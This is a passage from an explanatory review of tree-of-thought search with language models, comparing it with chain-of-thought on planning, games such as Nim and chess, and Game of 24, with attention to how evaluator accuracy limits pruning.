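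### What a fixed number of calls achieves

*Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (Pendurkar and Sharon, 2026) tested what small models can do with fewer model calls and less help from a program than RAP had. Each generated thought counted as one call, or as two if the model also had to evaluate it.

Their method, Levin tree search, saves the evaluation calls by using probabilities that the model has already produced. It always extends the state with the lowest

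cost(s) = g(s) / π(s)

where g(s) is the number of thoughts so far and π(s) is the probability that the model assigns to that whole sequence. Suppose the model gives action A a probability of 0.51 and action B 0.49. Their costs are 1/0.51 ≈ 1.96 and 1/0.49 ≈ 2.04, so the program extends A first. If A leads to two equally likely states, each has a cost of 2/0.255 ≈ 7.84, and the program switches to B. A depth-first search would stay below A until it reached an ending or ran out of options there, although the model barely preferred A to B.

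Pendurkar and Sharon compared it with a depth-first search guided by both the model's probabilities and its yes-or-no judgments. They gave the depth-first search enough calls to finish on every problem. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on Blocksworld:

| Shortest plan | Levin tree search | Depth-first search |
|---|---|---|
| 2 actions | 33.3% | 20.0% |
| 4 actions | 28.6% | 19.0% |
| 6 actions | 17.8% | 9.2% |
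| 8 actions | 10.6% | 4.6% |
| 10 actions | 8.0% | 7.1% |
| 12 actions | 6.5% | 0.0% |

On PrOntoQA, a test of logical deduction, the same model scored 70.4% with Levin tree search and 49.0% with depth-first search. The two methods did equally well on some tasks, including sorting short lists of numbers with this model. Beam search used up its budget quickly on all but the shortest problems because it extended three states at every level.

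Since the depth-first search finished on every problem, more calls would not have raised its score. The gap comes from the order in which the programs explored the tree and how they ranked the options. The setting that controls how strongly the search prefers likely thoughts made an even bigger difference, though it does not affect how the model generates them. On four-action problems with Llama 3.2 3B and 20 seconds per problem, accuracy was about 2% when the search treated likely and unlikely thoughts almost alike, and 10.5% to 12% with moderate settings. The experiment had no chain-of-thought baseline, so these results do not show how much tree search adds to ordinary prompting.

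It is odd at first sight that Llama 3.1 8B solved only a third of the two-action problems, when the older LLaMA-33B had solved all of them with RAP. Pendurkar and Sharon even built on the RAP code and grouped the problems in the same way. The programs, however, divide the work differently:

| Search | Who proposes actions? | What guides the search? | What ends a path? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamm and Ajanovic, basic version | the model | a fixed depth-first order | a goal check or the depth limit |
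| RAP | the program, which lists the legal ones | the model's probabilities and the number of goal conditions met | the program's goal check or the depth limit |
| Levin tree search | the model | the model's probabilities | the model's end-of-plan marker or the depth limit |

In Levin tree search, the model can propose an illegal action or declare a plan finished when it is not, and the search returns the first plan it selects that the model has declared finished. RAP prevents illegal actions and makes false claims that a plan is finished much less likely. Its larger budget also helps. The two scores are therefore a poor guide to which model plans better.

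The number of states Levin tree search extends before it reaches an ending is mathematically guaranteed to be at most the smallest value of g/π among the endings in the sampled tree. If the model gives each step of a four-step plan a probability of 0.5, the limit is 4/0.5⁴ = 64 states. For a 12-step plan with the same step probability, it is 49,152. But the endings include wrong plans, so the search can stay within this limit and still return a wrong answer.

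### Soundness and completeness

Planning researchers usually want a planner to be sound, meaning that every plan it returns is valid, and complete, meaning that it always finds a plan when one exists. *Thought of Search* (Katz, Kokel and colleagues, 2024) argues that tree-of-thought, RAP and similar methods are neither sound nor complete.

These searches are unsound because a model generates the states and can get them wrong. RAP, for example, lists the legal actions with a program, but if the model has mispredicted where the blocks are, the program's list will be wrong too. The searches are incomplete because they look at only some of the possible actions and limit the depth or number of attempts.

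The other objection is cost. Katz and colleagues projected how many model calls each method would need for the 502 Blocksworld problems in the RAP collection:

| Method | Calls per problem | Calls for 502 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting or chain-of-thought | 1 | 502 |
| Tree-of-thought | 5 × 5 × 16 = 400 | about 201,000 |
| RAP | 10 × 16 × (1 + 5) = 960 | about 482,000 |
| Thought of Search | none after the setup | 3.8 on average |

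The calculation assumes five actions per state, a beam of five for tree-of-thought and ten iterations for RAP. It also assumes that every search goes 16 actions deep, the length of the longest plan in the collection. Many of the problems have shorter plans, so this could overstate the number of calls. The figure of "hundreds of thousands of calls" given for the other methods in the published abstract is a projection that sets accuracy aside. Katz and colleagues did not run those methods to measure it.

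### Having the model write the search code

Their alternative is to call the model before the search instead of during it. They asked GPT-4 to write two short Python functions, one that lists every state that can follow from a given state and one that tests whether a state meets the goal. A person checked the code and pointed out errors, which took an average of 3.8 exchanges for Blocksworld. An ordinary breadth-first search then used the functions to solve the problems, with no further calls to GPT-4.

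Katz and colleagues repeated the process five times. Every version solved all 502 problems, taking between 0.56 and 9.7 seconds in total. Breadth-first search also guarantees the shortest plan. The search in the fastest version generated about 129,000 states. They estimated that calling GPT-4 for each step of that search would have taken about 14 days and cost more than $1,000.

The search is sound and complete if the two functions are correct and it has enough time and memory. But confirming that the code is correct is harder than it looks. The search solved 1,361 of the 1,362 Game of 24 puzzles and reported that the other had no solution. The goal test printed in the paper requires a result of exactly 24. For the numbers 3, 3, 8 and 8, the solution is 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3), which ordinary computer arithmetic rounds to slightly less than 24, so the printed code would miss it. This may well be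 the puzzle reported as unsolvable, since the collection ranks its puzzles by human solving time, which suggests that people have solved them all.

The Blocksworld problems were also small. Four blocks can be in 125 different states and five blocks in 866, counting those in which the hand holds a block. Ten blocks can be in about 105 million, and plain breadth-first search soon becomes impractical. *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2025) proposes having the model also write a heuristic function to direct the search toward promising states. Another follow-up, *Automating Thought of Search* by Cao, Katz and colleagues (2026), replaces the person's feedback with automatic tests of the code. It reached 100% accuracy in every domain they tried, again with few model calls.

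This approach is among the best ways to get a plan when the rules are clear enough to program, but it tests a different ability in the model than the other searches do. GPT-4 turned a description of Blocksworld into code, and the breadth-first search did all the planning. The score of 100% therefore shows that GPT-4 can formalise the rules with some help, but it is little evidence that GPT-4 can choose a good sequence of actions. The crossword test leaves out even more of the difficulty. Katz and colleagues supplied ten possible answers for each clue, including the correct one, so the search only had to fit the words together. In the original tree-of-thought experiment, GPT-4 had to think of the words itself.

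### Does a useful search need guarantees?

A search can be useful without being complete. STRIPS, a planning program from the 1970s, was sound but incomplete, yet Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026) call it a powerful planner for its time in *Position*. Sharon likewise notes that some effective search algorithms work even when the heuristic may overestimate the remaining cost. Soundness is easier to restore than completeness, because a program that checks every plan before returning it won't return a wrong one, although it may return none.

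*Position* accepts that generating plans and checking them works well when valid plans are common among a model's attempts. But valid plans can become extremely rare as plans get longer. If a model gets each action right 95% of the time and one mistake ruins the plan, a plan of 100 actions succeeds about 0.6% of the time. A checker would then have to check about 170 complete plans on average to find a valid one, or about 28,500 if each plan had 200 actions.

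A tree search can avoid this growth if a program checks every action as soon as the model proposes it. Each mistake then requires one extra proposal instead of a whole new plan, so the model would need only about 105 proposals for 100 actions and 211 for 200. This assumes that every mistake is an illegal action the program can recognise. The program would still accept a legal action that leads away from the goal, and the search would have to discover the problem later and go back.

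## What happens in games against an opponent?

In a planning problem, only the model's actions change anything, and a search succeeds once it finds one path to the goal. A single sequence of actions is not enough in a game, because the opponent also moves, and a move is good only if the player has an answer to every reply.

Mistakes can also be harder to recover from. A model can put back a misplaced block in Blocksworld, but a perfect tic-tac-toe opponent never loses and turns any mistake into a win. Rada and Lisý (2026) found in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* that GPT-5 mini chose an optimal move about 92% of the time in positions where the choice mattered. If a game had four such positions and the errors were independent, the model would avoid mistakes in only about 72% of games.

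### GTBench

*GTBENCH* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is an early comparison of the main prompting methods in games. Its scores are dated, since the strongest model it tested was the original GPT-4. The benchmark has ten games. Tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, Nim and Breakthrough (a race to the far side of a board) involve no luck or hidden information. The other six are Kuhn poker, liar's dice, the dice game pig, a blind auction, a negotiation and the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

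The researchers tested direct prompting, chain-of-thought, self-consistency with five chains, and tree-of-thought. In their tree-of-thought version, the model writes three candidate thoughts and votes three times to select one, then does the same for candidate moves. By this description, tree-of-thought takes 12 model responses per move, while direct prompting takes one. The design follows the creative writing task of Yao and colleagues. Unlike a conventional game program, it does not play out the opponent's possible moves.

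Each pair of players completed 50 matches per game, and each side went first in half of them. The score is the normalized relative advantage, or NRA:

NRA = (own points − opponent's points) / (own points + opponent's points)

In most of the games, a win is worth one point and a draw half a point. Suppose a model wins 30 matches, draws 4 and loses 16. It has 32 points and its opponent has 18, so its NRA is (32 − 18) / 50 = 0.28. An NRA of 1 means the model won every match, and −1 means it lost every match. In games such as the auction, the points are the rewards each player earns.

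The toughest opponent was a conventional Monte Carlo tree search with 1,000 simulations. In the four games without luck or hidden information, every model scored about −1 against it with every prompting method. These scores show how weak the models were, but they are too similar to show which prompting method is better. In most of the other games, the models scored close to 0 against conventional programs, and GPT-4 did better than the tree search at Kuhn poker.

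### Who gained from chain-of-thought?

Matches between language models were closer. In this table, the opponent always used direct prompting, and the scores are averages over the ten games:

| Model | Opponent | NRA, direct prompting | NRA, chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Llama-3-70b | GPT-3.5 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| CodeLlama-34b | GPT-3.5 | −0.01 | −0.09 |
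| CodeLlama-34b | GPT-4 | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Llama-2-70b | GPT-4 | −0.10 | −0.23 |

Chain-of-thought prompting slightly helped the stronger models or made no difference to them, and it hurt the weaker ones. Against GPT-3.5, the gap between the best and worst models grew from 0.14 to 0.22, but the ranking stayed the same.

Duan and colleagues conclude that advanced reasoning benefits powerful models and introduces errors in ordinary ones. The figures are too noisy to support much of this. If every match were an even contest with no draws, the difference between two of these averages would have a standard error (the typical size of a chance difference) of about 0.06. The gains of 0.02 and 0.03 and CodeLlama's loss of 0.08 could easily be luck. Only Llama-2-70b's drop of 0.13 is about twice the standard error.

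The scores may also understate how much chain-of-thought harmed the weaker models, because the researchers replaced any match that included an illegal move. In Breakthrough, CodeLlama completed 89% of its matches legally with direct prompting but 58% with chain-of-thought, so it needed about 86 matches to get 50 valid ones. Llama-2-70b's rate fell from 100% to 64%. Counting illegal moves as losses would have made chain-of-thought look worse for both models.

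The small gain in the table also depends on one particular chain-of-thought instruction. The researchers tried five others with GPT-3.5, and all of them did worse than direct prompting.

The paper presents its tree-of-thought results in charts and concludes only that advanced methods do not always help. Against an opponent that moved at random, chain-of-thought substantially improved only Mistral-7b-Orca, while the more elaborate methods generally lowered the other models' average scores. Mistral-7b-Orca was one of the smallest models tested, so it is an exception to the rule that reasoning helps only strong models.

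A hand check of 157 of GPT-4's chain-of-thought turns suggests why writing out a strategy was not enough. The most common error, in 45% of cases, was to make a reasonable plan and then choose a move that did not carry it out. In another 33%, GPT-4 missed an immediate win or loss.

In one of the paper's examples, the model plays a version of Nim in which players take matches from piles and whoever takes the last match loses. The piles had 3, 5 and 7 matches. Except near the end of the game, the winning method is to write each pile as a sum of powers of two and take matches so that every power appears an even number of times. Here 3 = 2 + 1, 5 = 4 + 1 and 7 = 4 + 2 + 1, so only the 1 appears an odd number of times, and taking one match from any pile makes it even. The model described the right method but made an arithmetic mistake and took four matches from the pile of five.

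### A tree that includes the opponent

*LLMs for Game Theory*, a January 2026 study by Banfi and Gamage, used a tree closer to a conventional game search. LLaMA-7B, a small model from 2023, played tic-tac-toe. In this experiment, a "chain of thought" is a simulated continuation of the game, with the model predicting both sides' moves. The multiple-chain method samples three continuations and chooses the first move by vote. The tree method considers up to three moves for the model at each turn, simulates every possible reply and keeps at most ten paths.

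The adaptive method branches only when the model's next-token probabilities suggest uncertainty, which it measures by their entropy, H = −Σ p log p. With logarithms in base 2, a 50–50 choice between two tokens has an entropy of 1 bit, while a 90–10 choice has about 0.47 bits. On 500 test boards, higher entropy tended to go with worse moves (a rank correlation of −0.47), so entropy was a useful but imperfect signal.

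The researchers also varied the solved examples in the prompt, which showed similar boards with their optimal moves. One version supplied a fixed number and another supplied more when the model was unsure. Each cell gives wins minus losses as a percentage of games, with the average number of model calls per game in brackets:

| Method | No examples | Fixed number of examples | Adaptive number of examples |
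|---|---|---|---|
| Move only | −11.6% (3) | −5.2% (4) | −2.8% (4) |
| One chain | −8.2% (13) | −2.6% (13) | −0.1% (15) |
| Three chains and a vote | −7.5% (24) | −1.2% (26) | +4.8% (28) |
| Tree | −2.7% (165) | +4.5% (178) | +9.8% (188) |
| Adaptive branching | −4.1% (48) | +3.8% (56) | +9.5% (48) |

The tree did best in every column, but it took 165 to 188 calls per game, compared with 3 or 4 for asking only for a move. Adaptive branching came close with about a quarter to a third of the tree's calls. The experiment did not test a vote among enough chains to match the tree's number of calls, so it does not show that branching was the best use of them.

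There are other reasons to be cautious about these results. With 100 games per setting, the difference between two settings can have a standard error of up to 14 percentage points. The gap between the tree and adaptive branching is therefore negligible, and even the rise from −11.6% to +9.5%, which Banfi and Gamage call significant, is not overwhelming evidence of a real difference. The fractional percentages are also odd, because wins minus losses over 100 games must be a whole number.

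The opponent's strength is unclear as well. The researchers describe it as suboptimal, but their formula makes it favour moves near the bottom of its own ranking. On an empty board, it would choose its top-ranked move only about 1% of the time. If the formula is printed correctly, even the best setting barely beat a very poor player.

### Newer models against stronger opponents

GTBench's finding that conventional search always won no longer holds. Rada and Lisý built a successor to the benchmark and ran most models at high reasoning effort. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 played Nim optimally and tic-tac-toe almost optimally. At Connect Four, which requires looking much further ahead, each lost all ten games to a Monte Carlo tree search with 5,000 simulations, after making an average of only 6 to 14 moves. Stronger models have come out since. The study also did not compare prompting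 methods, so it does not show whether a search program around these models would have helped.

Most newer benchmarks that vary the method change how much the model reasons rather than adding a tree search. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) tested 44 models in 30 chess games each against an opponent that moved at random. Reasoning models won an average of 45.4% of their games, compared with 0.7% for other models.

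That comparison involves different models, and chess skill explains only part of the difference. Unlike GTBench, this benchmark counts a repeated failure to give a valid move as a loss. Such failures ended 72% of the other models' games but only 24% of the reasoning models' games. When *ChessArena* (2025) listed the legal moves in the prompt, the share of moves that were legal rose from 72% to 97.5% for GPT-4.1 and from 10% to 96% for Qwen3-8B.

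Varying one model's reasoning effort gives a fairer test. In Kolasani and colleagues' experiment, o4-mini made a serious blunder on 11.2% of its moves at low effort and 4.2% at medium effort. More effort also raised other reasoning models' scores against the random player.

The effect was smaller in card games. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) generated new betting games so that models could not have memorised the solutions. The researchers compared high and low thinking budgets in four model families, using the same cards and opponents. All four won more chips with the larger budget. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 0.53 chips per game, the only statistically significant improvement, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 0.06. The five frontier models broke even against perfect play in 27 games that the researchers could solve exactly, so those games left little room for improvement.

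### Does reasoning still hurt weaker models?

*Spatial Reasoning in LLM Game Agents* (2026) tested models with only 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and thinking mode raised their win rates by about 36 percentage points overall. This newer evidence does not support a simple rule that reasoning helps strong models and hurts weak ones.

Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *When Reasoning Narrows the Move*, found that thinking mode clearly improved Qwen3-8B's moves in ordinary tic-tac-toe. It had little effect, or even a negative one, in three less familiar versions, such as one played on the corners of two joined cubes. The model may have benefited from knowing the ordinary game well. The prompt allowed step-by-step reasoning even with thinking mode off, so the comparison may understate what reasoning adds.

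Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025) studied games with a single move in *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory* and found almost the opposite of GTBench's pattern. Across 22 models and 13 games, chain-of-thought prompts tended to help when a model's original score was low. The score, τ, estimates how many levels deep a player reasons about the other player's choices.

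Chain-of-thought prompting had erratic effects. It raised Claude 3 Opus's score from 1.13 to 4.26 in the basic competitive game but lowered it from 3.39 to 0.27 in the basic cooperation game. GPT-4o's score in the competitive game fell from 1.54 to 0.51, so Claude 3 Opus went from scoring below GPT-4o to scoring above it. Each model played each game only 30 times, so some low scores would probably rise and some high scores fall in a second set of games even if the prompt had no effect.

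### Better puzzle scores, similar play

Few-shot prompting can also help one model and hurt another. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez et al., 2026) tested automatic methods for improving prompts on 559 chess puzzles. The simplest method, which added examples that the model had already solved, raised Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite's score from 26.3% to 32.4% but lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's from 31.7% to 23.2%.

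With the original prompt, Luna wrote about 1,500 tokens per move and Flash Lite wrote 14. One possible explanation is that short solved examples discouraged Luna from reasoning at length, as the examples in PlanBench may have done.

The researchers then took the best prompts for three models that had improved on the puzzles and had the models play up to ten moves against Stockfish, a very strong chess engine. They measured how much worse each move was than Stockfish's choice. None of the three models showed a statistically significant improvement. Flash Lite's average loss per move fell from 0.56 to 0.53 pawns, and its illegal attempts rose from 5 in 278 to 10 in 267. Unlike puzzles, which start from a position with a winning idea to find, most positions in a game require a player to choose between moves with no immediate reward.

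## When does branching help, and when does it add errors?

Tree search raised GPT-4's score by 70 percentage points on the Game of 24 but by only four points on school mathematics, and in GTBench the more elaborate methods mostly lowered models' scores against a random player. At every step of a branching search, the generator has to propose an option that can still lead to a solution, and the evaluator has to keep it. Several researchers have measured generation and evaluation separately by using a different model for each.

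### Swapping the generator and the evaluator

Yao and colleagues tried this on the Game of 24 in 2023, and Wang and colleagues did so again in 2024:

| Generator | Evaluator | 2023, submitted answer correct | 2024, submitted answer correct | 2024, any final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 74% | 74% | 76% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | 64% | 68% | 72% |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | 31% | 30% | 38% |
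| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 19% | 25% | 35% |
| GPT-4 | random choice | not tested | 0% | 4% |

When GPT-3.5 is both generator and evaluator, switching to a better evaluator adds 5 to 12 points to the submitted-answer score, while switching to a better generator adds 43 to 45. With GPT-4 as the generator, switching the evaluator from GPT-4 to GPT-3.5 cut the cost of 100 games in the 2024 experiment from $159.87 to $33.53, so evaluation accounted for at least 79% of the original cost.

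With random pruning (last row), the search does worse than a single chain of thought, so evaluation still matters. GPT-3.5 is probably a good enough evaluator here because judging a position in this game is mostly arithmetic, especially when only two numbers are left.

Wang and colleagues also tested having GPT-4 evaluate each thought once instead of three times. The accuracy of the submitted answers barely changed, from 74% to 73%. They write that performance drops significantly, but that drop was in the share of all final candidates that were correct, which fell from 40% to 35%.

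Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds*, ran similar swaps on the Game of 24 with downloadable models. The smallest evaluator was a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, and the others were Llama 3 models:

| Generator | Direct prompting | Chain-of-thought | Tree, 2B evaluator | Tree, 8B evaluator | Tree, 70B evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2.3% | 1.6% | 0.2% | 1.3% | 1.9% |
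| Llama 3 70B | 3.5% | 10.4% | 10.8% | 33.4% | 33.8% |

With the small generator, every tree search did worse than asking for the answer directly. With the large generator, tree search scored three times as high as chain-of-thought, but only if the evaluator had at least 8 billion parameters. Increasing the evaluator from 8 to 70 billion parameters barely raised the score.

The researchers conclude that the generator matters more than the evaluator, and that large models are not much better than small ones at judging steps. Accurate judgments still matter. When the researchers replaced the evaluator with a simulated one and raised its accuracy, the success rate rose, and it rose most with the strongest generator.

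They found that in the first two steps, fewer than a quarter of the generators' proposals could still lead to 24. The third step was easy even for an 8-billion-parameter model, but the generator then had to combine its three steps into one equation, and the smaller models often copied an example from the prompt instead. Part of the large generator's advantage therefore comes from writing the final equation correctly, which has little to do with search.

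### Do models recognise their own wrong answers?

The Game of 24 may be unusually easy to judge. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 say whether its own finished answers were correct on five other datasets:

| Dataset | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 99.2% | 15.6% | 93.7% |
| CSQA (common sense) | 98.7% | 6.0% | 90.1% |
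| MATH (competition mathematics) | 91.1% | 46.1% | 70.7% |
| HotpotQA (combining facts) | 99.4% | 2.9% | 67.5% |
| TheoremQA (university mathematics) | 94.5% | 23.2% | 54.7% |

An evaluator that approved everything would have nearly matched GPT-4's high overall accuracy in judging its own GSM8K answers, since the figures imply that about 93% of them were right. On HotpotQA, GPT-4 approved nearly all of its mistakes, perhaps because it could only check them against the same memory that had produced them. In the Game of 24, by contrast, it can try a few combinations and see whether they work.

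The wording of the request also affects how often a model rejects its own wrong answers. On MATH, GPT-4 rejected 46% of its wrong answers when asked for a yes or no, but only 15% when asked for a score from 1 to 10.

### How accurate does the evaluator have to be?

Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, controlled the evaluator's accuracy directly. CodeLlama-13B, a small programming model from Meta, wrote database queries for 700 questions from the Spider and Bird datasets and Python programs for 500 GSM8K problems. A simulated evaluator with access to the correct results scored the programs. It gave the true score with a set probability and the opposite score otherwise, so a program that deserved 0.9 would sometimes get 0.1.

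The main baseline was re-ranking, in which the model writes five complete programs and the evaluator picks one. Monte Carlo tree search did worse than re-ranking whenever the evaluator's accuracy was 80% or lower. At 90%, it improved sharply and began to do better than re-ranking, but it took at least 10 to 20 times as long. Even with a perfect evaluator, its lead was modest (76.2% to 71.0% on Spider and 29.3% to 27.0% on Bird), and only the Spider difference was statistically significant.

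Real models were less than 90% accurate on the database tasks. Given one right and one wrong query, GPT-3.5 picked the right one 67% of the time on Spider and 64% on Bird. GPT-4 Turbo picked it about 76% of the time on both. Running the queries and giving GPT-3.5 the results raised its accuracy to 90% on Spider and 89% on Bird. With these results, tree search and re-ranking still scored about the same (66.0% and 67.0% on Spider, 22.7% and 22.3% on Bird), but tree search took 263 seconds per Bird question, compared with 18 for re-ranking.

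The 90% figure is not a general threshold. The simulated mistakes were extreme because they completely reversed the score. The evaluator's task was also easier than in most tree-of-thought systems, because the generator finished each program before the evaluator scored it. In preliminary tests, models had judged unfinished programs poorly.

### What repeated pruning does to a good path

The number of judgments matters as much as their accuracy. Suppose only one branch at each step can lead to a solution, the search keeps one state at a time, and the evaluator's mistakes are independent. The right path then survives n steps with probability aⁿ, where a is the chance that the evaluator picks the right branch:

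| Pruning steps | Evaluator right 80% of the time | Evaluator right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51% | 86% |
| 6 | 26% | 74% |
| 10 | 11% | 60% |

The evaluator has to be right about 93% of the time to have an even chance of judging ten steps in a row correctly. A majority vote among three independent judgments would raise accuracy from 80% to 90%, and the chance of getting all ten steps right from 11% to 33%. But repeated judgments by one model are rarely independent. If GPT-4 wrongly labels "agend" a misspelling once, it will probably do so all three times.

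Most problems have more than one good branch, which makes mistakes less costly. Suppose a solution takes three steps, the generator proposes two candidates for each, and each candidate is good with probability p. The evaluator picks the good one with probability a when only one of them is good. The search then keeps a good candidate with probability

p² + 2p(1 − p)a

at each step. The same amount of writing would produce two complete chains, and the evaluator could choose between those instead. This is how often each method would succeed:

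| Method | p = 40% | p = 95% |
|---|---|---|
| One chain | 6% | 86% |
| Two complete chains, a = 80% | 10% | 93% |
| Two candidates per step, a = 80% | 16% | 94% |
| Two candidates per step, a = 65% | 11% | 90% |

Branching at every step helps most when a single step is likely to be wrong. When nearly every step is good, it does barely better than two complete chains. It does worse than two chains if the evaluator is less accurate on unfinished solutions (65%) than on finished ones (80%).

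This simple model fits the two best-known results. In the Game of 24, only about 40% of GPT-4's chains were still solvable after the first step. On GSM8K, GPT-4 solved 86% of the problems with a single chain. Solutions average about three steps, which implies that it got each step right about 95% of the time.

### Why some next steps are easy to find

Kang and colleagues offer an explanation for this difference. In 49 of the 50 GSM8K problems they examined, some equation has only one unknown at every step, so a solver can solve it and move on. To choose a step, the solver only needs to know which quantities are already available. Chain-of-thought therefore suits these problems, and searching over branches adds little.

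The Game of 24 has no known simple rule for choosing the first operation. A table with the best first move for every sequence of four numbers from 1 to 13 would need 13⁴ = 28,561 entries. But checking a finished equation is trivial. Kang and colleagues recommend a tree for problems like this, where a short solution exists but is hard to find. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 1,200 solutions to the game, and it failed every test puzzle, whether it wrote steps or only the answer.

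The argument uses ideas from complexity theory, which studies how difficulty grows with problem size. The theory is only a rough guide here because a game with four numbers is so small. A hard-to-find solution also doesn't always need a separate search program, since GPT-4 could search within one chain when given the Algorithm of Thoughts prompt.

A tree can also reduce how much a model needs to have learned. Kang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for flight routes between cities. To write a route directly, a model must have learned a good next stop for every pair of current city and destination, or about 23,700 pairs for 154 cities. In the tree version, the model only had to list the direct flights from one city at a time, and a program did the breadth-first search. With GPT-3.5, the tree did slightly better than the chain for large cities and much better for mid-sized ones. GPT-3.5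 did about as well when it wrote out the whole search itself, though GPT-4 had more trouble with that.

Dividing thoughts into smaller steps can also help. In the Game of 24, Kang and colleagues had the model choose two numbers first and then an operation, and build the final equation in steps. This substantially raised the success rate. The model missed fewer valid moves and made fewer mistakes with the remaining numbers and the final equation.

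### When more branches make things worse

A larger search gives the evaluator more opportunities to be wrong. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) tested this with two 7-billion-parameter models on GSM8K and MATH. It compared a beam search guided by a trained evaluator with a baseline that generated solutions independently. A problem counted as solved if any final answer was correct, which in effect gave both methods a checker to pick out the correct answer.

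When each method produced one final answer, tree search scored higher, sometimes by more than 20 points. When each produced 32 answers, tree search scored about 20 to 30 points lower on MATH, even though it generated eight candidate steps for every path it kept. The gap tended to grow with difficulty. With one type of evaluator, tree search trailed by 3 points on the easiest MATH problems and 24 on the hardest. This counts against tree search because hard problems are the usual reason for using it.

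Yu and colleagues found that in 77% to 89% of the failed searches, the generator had produced a partial solution that could have led to the right answer, but the evaluator had dropped every such path at some step. Generating more candidates per step didn't fix this and sometimes made it worse, because each extra candidate is another chance for a wrong step to get a high score.

Inconsistent scores can also waste computation, even when they don't remove any paths. *Don't Get Lost in the Trees* (2025) describes searches that keep switching between paths and leave many unfinished.

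An evaluator can accept a bad step or reject a good branch, and the two mistakes have different effects. *ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed long chains of thought by Qwen3-8B on the Game of 24, logic puzzles and PlanBench. It turned each chain into a tree and used programs to work out which states could still lead to a solution. The model's own checks seldom caught a step that didn't follow from what it had established. Chains with such a step had 2.9 times the odds of a wrong final answer, compared with other chains of the same length on the same task. Rejecting a good branch typically led to extra searching that used more than a third of the chain's tokens, but it did not make a wrong answer more likely.

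Unlike a model writing a single chain, a beam search can't return to an idea it rejected. Wrongly rejecting a branch can therefore make it miss the solution, in addition to using extra tokens. On PlanBench, Qwen3-8B rarely branched, and its checks missed illegal steps, which accumulated until the whole plan was wrong.

### Are newer models better evaluators?

Newer models are much better at spotting wrong final answers. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) had nine reasoning models grade solutions to school and competition mathematics problems. Every model, from o1 to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, marked down at least 97.4% of the solutions with flawed reasoning and a wrong answer.

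When the reasoning was flawed but the answer was right, the models caught far fewer, from 25% for o1 to 83% for Claude Fable 5. People caught 75% on an easier set of problems. The models often solved the problem themselves and compared answers instead of checking each step. This shortcut doesn't work directly on a partial solution, which has no answer to compare. But some of the flaws were missing or shuffled steps, which might not mislead a search, so the test may understate how useful these models would be as evaluators.

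Evidence from actual searches is less encouraging, but it comes from older and smaller models. In *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) used ten models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to guide beam searches in mathematics and programming. A score of 0 means the search did only as well as the generator's ordinary answer without search, and 1 means it did as well as a search with perfect choices. The best model scored 0.14, and several of the small ones scored below 0. A process reward model, which is trained to score individual steps, reached 0.20. If the ordinary answer were right 50% of the time and perfect choices would give 80%, a score of 0.20 would mean 56%.

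These specialised models also struggle with very hard mathematics. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tests whether an evaluator can find the faulty steps in leading models' solutions to recent olympiad problems. According to *Reasoning Jury* (2026), the strongest process reward models scored only 0.35 to 0.60 out of 1 on a measure that requires doing well on both correct and incorrect steps.

None of these experiments used the strongest models of 2026 to prune a tree. Those models are probably much better at it than GPT-4 was, but how much better is unclear.

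### When should a tree beat a chain?

The evidence favours tree-of-thought over chain-of-thought under these conditions:

- The model often goes wrong in a single chain but can list a good step when asked for several. GPT-4 could do this in the Game of 24, while Llama 3 8B could not and did worse with a tree than with direct prompting.
- The evaluator can test a partial solution in some way, for instance by trying out combinations or running code. Seeing the results of database queries raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 67% to 90%, whereas GPT-4 had no such help on HotpotQA and rejected only 3% of its wrong answers.
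- There are few pruning steps, or the program can return to branches it left. On crosswords, for example, GPT-4's search did much worse without backtracking, though it also had fewer steps.
- No simple rule gives the next step. If one does, as in most of GSM8K, a chain can follow it.
- Many complete attempts are unaffordable, or there is no checker to choose among them. With a checker and 32 answers, independent attempts overtook guided search in Yu and colleagues' experiments.

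## What changes when the model already reasons before it answers?

A tree-of-thought program has a model propose steps, judge them and abandon the bad ones. Reasoning models learn in training to do much of this within a single long answer. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026), a study of Gemini 3.0 Pro on Blocksworld, describes the model's thinking tokens as a working memory in which it runs a depth-first search through the towers. With a reasoning model, the evaluator no longer needs worked steps in the prompt or a search program around the model, but can usually set only an effort level or a token limit, rather than the number of branches and the pruning rule that tree-of-thought lets them choose.

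The model's search within its own reasoning can also go wrong. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) extracted every candidate solution that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote while thinking about four kinds of puzzle, and checked each with a simulator. On easy puzzles, the model often found a correct solution early and then explored wrong ones. On harder puzzles, it tried wrong solutions first and found a correct one late. On the hardest, it often stuck with an early wrong solution and never reached a correct one.

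### How direct is a direct answer?

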